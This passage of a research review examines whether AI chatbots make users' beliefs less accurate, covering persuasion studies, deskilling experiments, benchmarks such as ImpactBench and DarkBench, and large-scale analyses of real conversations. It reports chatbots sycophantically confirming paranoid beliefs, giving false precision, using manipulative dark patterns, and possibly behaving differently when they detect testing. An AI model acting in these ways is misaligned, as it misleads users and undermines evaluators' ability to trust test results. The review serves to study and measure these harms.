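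Part of the explanation is that a total count combines cues that went with opposite results. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model turned them against an outside group or made them doubt their surroundings. Fear and guilt may put people off, but the researchers did not randomly assign individual cues, so the model could also have used these appeals mainly on people who were already resisting. The appeals would then look ineffective even if they had worked on some of those people.

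The two versions also had the same goal and could use the same arguments. If most of the persuasion comes from information, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, adding threats or guilt to an already informative conversation might change little. The count also doesn't measure how strong a cue was, so a passing mention of risk and a vivid warning about a dying parent could both count once.

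Results also differed significantly between India and the other two countries in most comparisons, so a model that has little influence on British participants could have more influence elsewhere.

### Giving the invented supplement a right answer

None of the study's belief measures can show whether people became less accurate. Participants rated their support for a policy, divided money between two invented funds, or chose between two invented supplements. One fund was riskier but might earn more, and one supplement worked better but had more side effects, so the best choice depended on what the person cared about. If a participant went from 60 to 90 in favour of a supplement, their preference got stronger, but it can't be scored for accuracy because neither supplement was the correct choice.

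The researchers had good ethical reasons to use invented products, and they could also invent trial results for them so that there would be a right answer. Suppose supplement A helped 60 out of 100 people and supplement B helped 40. The AI would see the full results and be told to argue for B, while a comparison group would read the results for themselves. Everyone would then say how likely it is that A helped more people in the trial.

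A Brier score would measure how much less accurate users' beliefs became because of the conversation, and the transcripts would show how the AI misled them. If users misled by appeals to guilt and users misled by the omission of a trial result turned out equally wrong, developers would know that screening for manipulative language catches only some of the harm.

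## Do people judge worse on their own after relying on an AI?

People often do worse on their own straight after using an AI that gave them the answers. Randomised experiments have found this with fractions, reading comprehension and school mathematics. It is much less clear that the loss lasts, or that using a chatbot makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

### The withdrawal test

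The best way to find out is a withdrawal test, which has four steps:

1. Measure how well people judge without help.
2. Give a randomly chosen half of them an AI for a while.
3. Take it away.
4. Test everyone on new questions of the same difficulty.

The questions have to be new because remembering the AI's answer to an old one doesn't show skill. As in experiments on belief, the comparison group shows how much scores would have changed anyway, and a delayed test shows whether an effect lasts.

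Suppose people who use an AI and people who practise alone both start at 60% correct. A month later, the AI users still score 60%, but the others have improved to 70%. Comparing the AI users' scores only with their own earlier scores would show no harm, even though they score 10 points lower than if they had practised alone.

A low score after withdrawal can have several causes, which call for different remedies:

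- *Lost skill.* People can no longer do what they once could. They score below their own starting level even when they try hard.
- *Skill never acquired.* The AI did the work that would have taught them. Their score stays level while the other group's rises.
- *Lower effort.* They still have the skill but don't bother to use it. They skip questions or rush, and paying them for right answers closes the gap.
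- *Lower self-trust.* They judge as well as before but doubt the result. Their confidence falls, while their best guesses are as accurate as ever.

### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind in the United States. Some participants worked on a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

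| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

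The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The exclusions, which also covered a simple attention check, removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the comparison group lost its weakest members. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, the exclusions were about equal, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) reported a solve rate about 20% lower after AI use, which fits the first experiment; the second implies about 8%.

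AI users skipped more problems, but this can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. In the second experiment, AI users solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the comparison group. But low effort can also lead to careless wrong answers, and participants earned nothing for correct ones. Offering half of them a bonus for correct answers would have shown how much of the gap was due to effort.

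Missed practice is another likely cause, since the comparison group had just worked through 11 problems by themselves and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong. Ten minutes seems too short for an adult to forget how to add fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that after people watch an AI finish a problem in seconds, doing one by hand feels slower and more tiring than before. They tested people immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next morning. However, they cite one trial by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

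### A month of checking the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied the ability to spot fake news, a skill closer to everyday belief formation. Their 67 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, completed three sessions two weeks apart. In each session they judged four news items, each with a headline and a picture. Half of the items were AI-generated fakes. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

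The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by an average of 21 percentage points. On new items, which people judged without the chatbot just after using it, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week zero.

That fall is measured from week zero, when participants judged the new items after their first conversations with the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a comparison with "before the study started". Participants' accuracy at the start of later sessions, two weeks after they last used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week four than at the start of week zero, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 2, so the difference may have been chance. If people had largely recovered by the next session, tiredness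 or a passing reliance on the chatbot explains the larger fall better than a lost skill does. The new items came at the end of a 40-minute session, and the researchers themselves mention fatigue.

The study also had no group without the chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. People who judged headlines three times in a month for a flat fee might have become careless anyway. The researchers also drew the items at random from a pool of 49 and didn't report matching them for difficulty, so the fakes in week four may have been harder to spot.

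Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, compared with 1.5 points (not significant) on real items. This counts against the idea that people had just become more inclined to call everything real, since that would have raised their accuracy on real items.

The finding that about a quarter of participants thought they were improving as they got worse is also shaky. It is based on written comments, from which the researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as moving from scepticism in week zero to saying, by week four, that the AI had taught them something. But the 15-point fall is an average over all 67, so it doesn't show that those 18 got worse. The classification also looks loose, because the researchers quote one participant, P48, as an example both of people who grew more sceptical of the AI and of people who became dependent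 on it. Asking participants to predict their own scores would have been a more direct test.

The researchers also collected a confidence rating with every judgement. Anyone with the data could calculate Brier scores and see whether people became confidently wrong about fakes or just unsure. That would help distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of self-trust.

### Giving answers or asking questions

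What the AI does during the conversation seems to matter a good deal. In the second fractions experiment, participants reported how they had used GPT-5:

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, never had it | – | 77% | 7% |

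People who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group, and people who asked for answers did much worse. They had all scored similarly on three easy problems at the start, so the people who asked for answers weren't obviously weaker to begin with.

But participants chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it scored 12 points higher than the comparison group, although neither group had any help from AI. Presumably people who turn down answers are more interested in fractions or better at them. Some of the answer-seekers' 12-point shortfall could likewise come from existing differences in interest or ability.

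The most convincing evidence on answers and questions comes from a school trial that avoided this problem by assigning the tools at random. Tsipursky (2026) describes the trial in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics with ordinary classroom methods, a chatbot that would supply answers, or an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot's users scored 17% worse than students who had practised without AI, while the tutor's users did no worse.

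Rani and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the conversations about news in their study. They had a model label each conversation for 21 tactics, then correlated the tactics with accuracy on fake items. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.) Guiding questions, such as "What details can you verify?", were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18) and higher accuracy alone afterwards (0.29). When the chatbot gave away the answer at the start, people tended to do worse in the unaided test that opened each session (−0.31). Asking users how confident they were was associated with lower accuracy afterwards (−0.42), which should concern researchers who ask for confidence ratings.

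MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* concludes from these results that systems that guide people's reasoning are better for learning than those that give answers. The school trial supports that conclusion, but the correlations add little. With 21 tactics and three measures of accuracy, about three correlations would pass the usual significance test by chance, and the one between guiding questions and accuracy afterwards only just passed. Users' accuracy may also have influenced which tactics the chatbot used. It backed up people who were right and argued with people who were wrong, so users who were already good at spotting fakes would have had different conversations.

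Tsipursky mentions a field study in which inexperienced employees appeared to retain what they had learned with an AI's help.

### Doctors who look for bowel growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

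The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only this one study. The study only partly tests the effect of withdrawing AI, because the doctors still had it on other days and no clinic went without it for comparison. The clinics carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España that a heavier workload could explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues attributed the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, so the mix of patients may also have changed. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

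Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the clinics had it (though not significantly so after adjustment). A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection rates both with and without the AI. Lost skill would lower the rate with the AI only if the AI failed to make up for it. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, about as often as before.

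In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared how 13 doctors in Norway performed before they had an AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
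|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone.

That is possible, but the Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. The results are also statistically compatible with a fall among the experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held up, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*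 calls "a reassuring signal". But that study has a similar weakness, because doctors may improve over three years whatever tools they use.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order.

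### Essays and brain activity

A four-month MIT study of 54 people is often cited as evidence that AI weakens thinking. Participants wrote essays with or without a language model while researchers recorded their brain activity. According to Cramer, people who wrote unaided had much higher brain connectivity, and those who used the model did worse on linguistic and behavioural measures.

The study is small, and brain connectivity is a poor stand-in for judgement. Someone who lets an AI write an essay will do less mental work during the writing, just as someone using a calculator does less arithmetic. The recordings don't show whether they would later reason badly without the AI or believe anything false. Testing participants' unaided judgement on the essay topics some weeks later would be more informative.

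### When losing a skill does no harm

Doctors may no longer need some skills that technology replaces. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade says they don't need to, because the newer methods can also deal with many of those complications.

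Even the most alarming reading of the news study leaves room for this argument. Suppose a chatbot adds 21 points to people's accuracy when they have it and costs them 15 when they don't. If they have it for a share *s* of their judgements, their average accuracy changes by

21*s* − 15(1 − *s*),

which is a gain whenever *s* is above about 42%. Most people with a phone could manage that.

The calculation weights all judgements equally, but those people make without the AI may be the most serious, such as a diagnosis during a network failure. Eric Poon, a health information officer at Duke Health, says in Tanner's article that clinicians are already uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable, and asks which skills they need to retain. Chehade's example also had a risky period, when surgeons could not yet treat the complications of keyhole surgery with keyhole techniques and some patients still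 needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen.

A skill can also matter while the AI is available, because people need it to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 questions out of 100 wrong. A user who can still judge the subject catches six of the errors and is left with four false beliefs, while a user who has lost the skill catches one and is left with nine. The skill matters less as AI becomes more accurate, but rarer errors may also be harder to notice, since people get less practice finding them.

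Some skills are needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. The physician Rachael Bedard has a similar concern about medicine, described in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026). Bedard is confident of having mastered a doctor's work and finds AI helpful, but worries about students who have it available while they are still learning. Studies of experienced doctors can't show whether this worry is justified, because trainees have no earlier level of skill to compare against. Researchers would have to compare trainees who learned with AI to trainees who learned without it.

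The withdrawal test measures only how people cope without the AI. To find out whether they can still check its answers, researchers could give the AI back at the end, plant a few errors in what it says, and compare how many errors long-term users and first-time users catch.

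## Can automated tests stand in for studies of people?

Automated tests can't yet stand in for studies of people. They show how a model behaves when a simulated user pressures it, and they can cover many models at once. But the papers that introduced the main tests don't show that the scores predict whether real users end up with less accurate beliefs.

Developers have good reason to want automated tests, because human trials are slow and expensive, and ethics limits how far the trials can mislead participants. The news study by Rani and colleagues took a month to test one chatbot, and models change faster than that. The ImpactBench paper, from October 2026, tested GPT-5.6 models but already cites an OpenAI document about an update to GPT-6.

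A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the last one. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond when a user proposes a personal or professional relationship, such as asking the chatbot to be a boyfriend or financial adviser. A late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.2% for keeping its distance, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. A human trial of the first model would have been a poor guide to the second. MIT Media Lab suggests that companies run ImpactBench before each release and track which behaviours improve or get worse.

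### From scenario to verdict

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines a written scenario, a simulated user, the model under test and a model judge. In one example, a learner is choosing between a design course and a programming course, and the benchmark tests whether the chatbot invites the learner to weigh the options.

1. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the scenario. It sets out the learner's circumstances, a reason for asking and a hidden goal of making the chatbot fail. It also plans moves for particular turns, such as stressing the enrolment deadline at turn three.
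2. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner and presses for a direct recommendation. Software adds typing errors to its messages.
3. The model under test replies, for up to six turns, without seeing the scenario.
4. GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge, reads the conversation and a definition of the behaviour, and decides whether the behaviour occurred. If the chatbot only wrote its own comparison of the courses, that doesn't count as inviting the learner to think.

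The planned moves make the comparison between models fairer, because every model faces the same difficult moments. Experts rated 81.4% of sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic. But a simulated user can write like a real person and still know more than that person would. The simulated user in Cahyono's study, for example, may already have known what the answers left out. ImpactBench also never measures what the simulated user believes before or after the conversation.

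Data from real users may help automated tests predict how accurately people answer questions with a model's help. *ChatBench* collected 7,336 conversations in which people worked on 396 questions with one of two models. The models' accuracy on their own did not predict the accuracy of people using them. But training a user simulator on part of the data raised the correlation between its estimates and the real results by more than 20 points on questions left out of the training.

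### ImpactBench's scores for learning and agency

ImpactBench has 809 metrics, each covering one behaviour. It tests ten models on three scenarios per metric, each with a teenage and an adult version, for a total of 48,540 conversations. A model passes 460 of the metrics by showing a helpful behaviour and the other 349 by avoiding a harmful one.

| Average pass rate | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
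|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Cognition and judgement | 71.0% | 51.0% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Learning had the lowest pass rates of all 14 areas in both columns. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in". In a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, a chatbot that supplied answers lowered later exam scores, which gives some reason to worry about this behaviour. But ImpactBench can't show that anyone learned less, because the student was simulated.

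MIT Media Lab states that the scores do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or directly measure effects on users. The 16.3% therefore does not mean that chatbots undermine learning in five out of six real conversations. The simulated users had instructions to keep pushing and to change tactics if the model deflected them. Experts judged that 70.9% of sampled conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. A real student who asks once and accepts a hint may never see the behaviour the test provoked.

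Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that six-turn conversations can't show how users' beliefs change, whether their skills erode or how well they learn when to trust a chatbot. Some metrics could also score a response as a failure when it improves the user's beliefs. In physical health, models avoided harmful behaviour only 34.9% of the time, largely because they offered diagnoses or recommended medication without a clinician. Those behaviours can be dangerous, but a correct diagnosis makes the user's beliefs more accurate.

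One set of results may reflect a fault in the test. All ten models failed all 420 conversations that checked for harmful intrusions into users' planning. The researchers say they need to audit the rubric and the verdicts before they blame the models.

### How far to trust the judge

To test repeatability, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna judge the same 240 conversations three times. All three verdicts matched for 82.5% of the conversations, so about one in six would have passed or failed depending on the run.

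Nineteen outside experts also reviewed conversations, and the judge matched their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Only 36 conversations had more than one reviewer, so this figure probably means 30 out of 36. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 92%.

The experts often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.538 for whether a chatbot suggested breaks or limits, but only 0.121 for whether it gave a learner "scaffolded" support, meaning help that leaves the learner to do the reasoning. Reviewers pointed out that listing the steps of a solution is different from supporting someone's reasoning.

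Models scored worst on learning. Experts also agreed least on a learning metric, though it was only one of many and they were rating an earlier set of models. Some of the low score may come from a definition that many teachers would not accept, and a more consistent judge wouldn't fix that.

A judge model may also be biased towards models from its own family. GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the ten models under test, and it had the second-highest pass rate for both helpful and harmful behaviours, behind GPT-5.6 Terra. Both models may deserve their scores, but rerunning the same judge can't rule out bias. Two earlier benchmarks used judges from several companies, which is a better check.

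### DarkBench and HumanAgencyBench

| | ImpactBench | DarkBench | HumanAgencyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 10 | 14 | 25 |
| Tests per model | 4,854 | 660 | 3,000 |
| User messages per test | Up to 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Main judge | GPT-5.6 Luna | Three models | o3 |

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts intended to provoke six manipulative behaviours, or "dark patterns". On average, models showed the targeted behaviour in 48% of cases. The rate was 79% for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, and 13% for sycophancy. The low figure for sycophancy is weak evidence about long conversations, since each test used only one message. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

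Kran and colleagues found signs of favouritism. When judges graded whether chatbots promoted their own maker's products, the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models than the GPT and Claude judges were. Sturgeon and colleagues' results were more reassuring. They graded 20 models with three judges besides o3, and the rankings for each behaviour were very similar to o3's, with correlations of at least 0.914.

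HumanAgencyBench tests six behaviours, two of which are closely related to users' beliefs. In one test, the user sends a dense paragraph containing a single false statement and makes no request. Models averaged 39.6% of the points for correcting it. In the other, students ask to be guided without being told the answer. Models averaged 33.5%, often losing points because they gave the answer anyway.

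The researchers also had 468 crowdworkers grade a sample of 900 responses. The judge model, o3, agreed with the average human score better than individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others (alphas of 0.583 and 0.320), which suggests that it is at least as good a grader as a typical crowdworker. But the crowdworkers were reading someone else's conversation, so their grades don't show whether a real student would have learned anything. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials to find out what effects these behaviours have.

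### Predicting how far people's beliefs move

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, compared automated scores with changes in people's beliefs. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains 1,035 conversations between GPT-4o and people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants chose an everyday question, rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to the chatbot for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

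In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial. For example, a person wondering whether to spend more time on their career might get a chatbot that secretly favoured productivity over wellbeing. The statement in that case was "Overworking can improve life outcomes".

The researchers first tried existing methods of detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant correlation with how far people's ratings moved, which fits the weak link that Akbulut and colleagues found between manipulative cues and belief change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a significant correlation of only 0.137.

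Four language models then predicted each person's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating. In the table, the average miss is how far predictions were from the actual ratings, on average. The average lean shows whether predictions were too high (+) or too low (−) overall.

| | Correlation with actual change | Average miss | Average lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 points | −1.3 |
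| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 points | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 points | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 points | −0.1 |

The correlations are much better than chance, but even GPT-4o's accounts for only about 21% of the variation between people (0.46 squared). People's ratings moved up or down by nearly 16 points on average, so predicting "no change" every time would have missed by the same amount. Only GPT-4o's average miss was clearly smaller. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores did not consistently help.

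The leans were statistically significant for every model except DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues take GPT-4o's negative lean as a sign that it treats people's beliefs as more stable than they are. That doesn't follow, because ratings moved in both directions. If a person's rating fell by 10 points and the model predicted a fall of 20, the prediction would be 10 points too low even though the model had overestimated the change.

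For comparing chatbots, a consistent bias of two or three points matters more than a typical error of 15. Developers need each chatbot's average effect, and over 1,000 conversations, random errors of about 20 points mostly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of roughly 20/√1000, or 0.6 points. The bias does not shrink as conversations are added. It wouldn't affect the ranking if it were the same for every chatbot, but Llama's predictions were worse when the chatbot had a harmful incentive, because they overestimated the shift. Uneven errors like this could distort a comparison between a harmful chatbot and a harmless one.

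Predictions were also most accurate when the chatbot's steering was easiest to see. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 when the chatbot had a harmful incentive and used the person's profile. When the chatbot used the profile for a beneficial purpose, the four models' correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.34.

All four predictors are now old, and none was trained for the task, so newer or specially trained models may do better. But PUPPET still couldn't test how well they predict lost accuracy, because many of its statements, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", have no clear truth value.

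### A good judge with the wrong ranking

Researchers usually validate a model judge by comparing its judgments with those of human raters. A judge can agree closely with the raters and still rank models in the wrong order on harm.

Suppose two chatbots each have 100 conversations about claims with known answers. Raters and a judge check the transcripts for flattery, and researchers separately measure how much each user's Brier score worsens. Chatbot A flatters users often, but this barely affects their beliefs. Chatbot B flatters less, but in 20 other conversations it omits a decisive caveat, which neither the raters nor the judge notices.

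| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters find flattery | 30 conversations | 10 conversations |
| Judge finds flattery | 30 conversations | 10 conversations |
| Judge and raters agree | 96 conversations | 98 conversations |
| Brier score worsens by 0.02 | 30 conversations | 10 conversations |
| Brier score worsens by 0.20 | 0 conversations | 20 conversations |
| Average worsening | 0.006 | 0.042 |

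The judge's ratings match the raters' 97% of the time, far more often than ImpactBench's judge matched its experts. The judge ranks chatbot A as worse than chatbot B because A's responses contain three times as much flattery, but B does seven times as much damage to users' beliefs. Even 100% agreement would not correct the ranking, because the raters missed the same caveats as the judge.

### What validation would require

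To validate an automated test as a substitute for human studies, researchers would have to show that its scores predict measured changes in the accuracy of people's beliefs. The predictions must hold for cases that played no part in designing the test:

- *New models*, because a later model may mislead people in a different way. The main PUPPET conversations all came from GPT-4o, so they can't show whether predictions carry over.
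- *New topics*, because a test that works for questions about careers may fail for questions about medicines.
- *New users*, because the same behaviour can affect people differently, as Akbulut and colleagues found when they compared countries.

The researchers would publish the automated scores first, then randomly assign people to one of the chatbots or a comparison group and measure their Brier scores. About 450 people per group would be enough to detect a worsening of 0.02 under the assumptions used earlier. Ten chatbots and one comparison group would therefore need about 5,000 people, half as many as in the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

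Ten chatbots would still be too few to establish how closely automated scores track measured harm. If the two had a correlation of 0.6 in a sample of that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.89. Researchers could easily add more cases by giving the same model different instructions, for example to flatter users or leave out caveats. The scores should also predict harm better than a simple rule, such as assuming that each new model does as much harm as the one it replaces.

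Even a validated test could stop working once developers train models to pass it. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using their scores as targets, while Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use failures on learning and autonomy in training. A chatbot trained this way might learn to ask "What do you think?" and then give the same answer as before, which could pass the test without helping the user to reason. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a possibility the ImpactBench researchers could not rule out. Developers would therefore need to repeat the human trials from time to time, particularly after a sudden rise in scores.

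In the meantime, automated tests can help researchers decide what to study in people. Although the student was simulated, Claude Sonnet 5 did write the essay. A trial could give some real students that version of the chatbot and others a version that doesn't write essays for them, then test both groups without the chatbot.

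## What do records of real conversations show?

Records of real conversations show that chatbots sometimes confirm unfounded beliefs, and that some users then talk and act as though convinced. In the largest study, severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But we can't tell from such records how many people came away with less accurate beliefs than they would otherwise have had, because the records include no comparison condition and rarely show what a person believed beforehand.

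### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 user conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment": less accurate beliefs, value judgements that are not really the user's own, and actions that go against the user's values. For beliefs, they measured *reality distortion potential*, or whether a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about the world. They did not count role-play or fiction.

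The analysis had four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or about 7%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief.
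4. Opus summarised the behaviour it had found, software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group.

To protect privacy, the researchers saw only totals and group descriptions, which included illustrative phrases but no long quotes, so they could not check individual verdicts in the main sample. While developing the method, they found that the descriptions did not always match the underlying conversations.

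The table gives an example of each level from the rating instructions, with approximate frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Reality distortion potential | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | A user with headaches fears a brain tumour. The chatbot says other causes are likelier and recommends a doctor. | About 98% |
| Mild | A user asks if 5G masts weaken the immune system. The chatbot says there has been "a lot of debate". | 1 in 60 |
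| Moderate | A user thinks a neighbour is spying through their television. The chatbot agrees that this is possible and says to unplug it. | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | A user wants to invest their life savings using moon phases to predict Bitcoin. The chatbot calls the method a possible "genuine edge". | 1 in 1,300 |

### How common it was

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases among them. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048%, or about 720 conversations in the sample.

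The search for actual distortion covered moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing the second figure by the first doesn't show that most severe cases ended in a false belief. Moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. The two groups together came to about 7,200 conversations, so signs of actual distortion turned up about a tenth as often as the potential for it.

The risk was much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. (Anthropic's description of the same chart gives about 9.5% for relationships.) The 8% also includes cases in which the chatbot wrote a user's message to a partner or judged who was in the wrong, so it is not a rate of false beliefs. Across all topics,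 moderate or severe potential for distorted actions was nearly twice as common as for distorted beliefs.

Estimates of prevalence depend heavily on which behaviour researchers count and which conversations they include. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted in Willison (2026), reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for such guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates are far higher than 1 in 1,300 because they exclude requests for help with code or homework and count milder behaviour, such as an unwillingness to push back. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in guidance about relationships, so the rates from December 2025 may already be out of date.

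OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. But the figure doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on these people, many of whom would have been ill anyway.

### Agreement and false precision

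Chatbots most often distorted beliefs through sycophantic validation, which means telling users that they were right. They rarely did so by making things up. In one group of severe cases, users came to believe that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. The chatbot treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

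The next most common problem was false precision, where the chatbot gives a specific answer to a question nobody could answer, such as predicting that someone's ex "will break within 7–10 days". Fabrication was less common than either. The most frequent subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Fact-checking would miss much of this, because no source records whether a particular colleague holds a grudge.

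Some of a chatbot's confident claims about other people's minds will be true, but the rating instructions count them all as distortion because the chatbot can't know. That is reasonable if the concern is calibration, since users who become nearly certain of such claims, like the woman who was left off an email, will be overconfident even if 60% of the claims are true. But the label doesn't show that any particular user's beliefs became less accurate, and a user whose suspicion was correct ended up closer to the truth.

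Users usually took an active part in the distortion. They asked for confirmation, built on the answers and seldom checked them against anything else. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew over time.

### How accurate were the ratings?

Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with those of one human labeller on 50 conversations. Both rated each conversation on seven scales, so only 50 of the 350 comparisons concern reality distortion. Opus matched the labeller exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

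Agreement within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. A judge that rated every moderate case severe and every other case correctly would score 100%, yet it would raise the reported rate of severe potential from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 200. Because there was only one labeller, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed. The judge came from the same company as the chatbots it judged, which may have biased its ratings.

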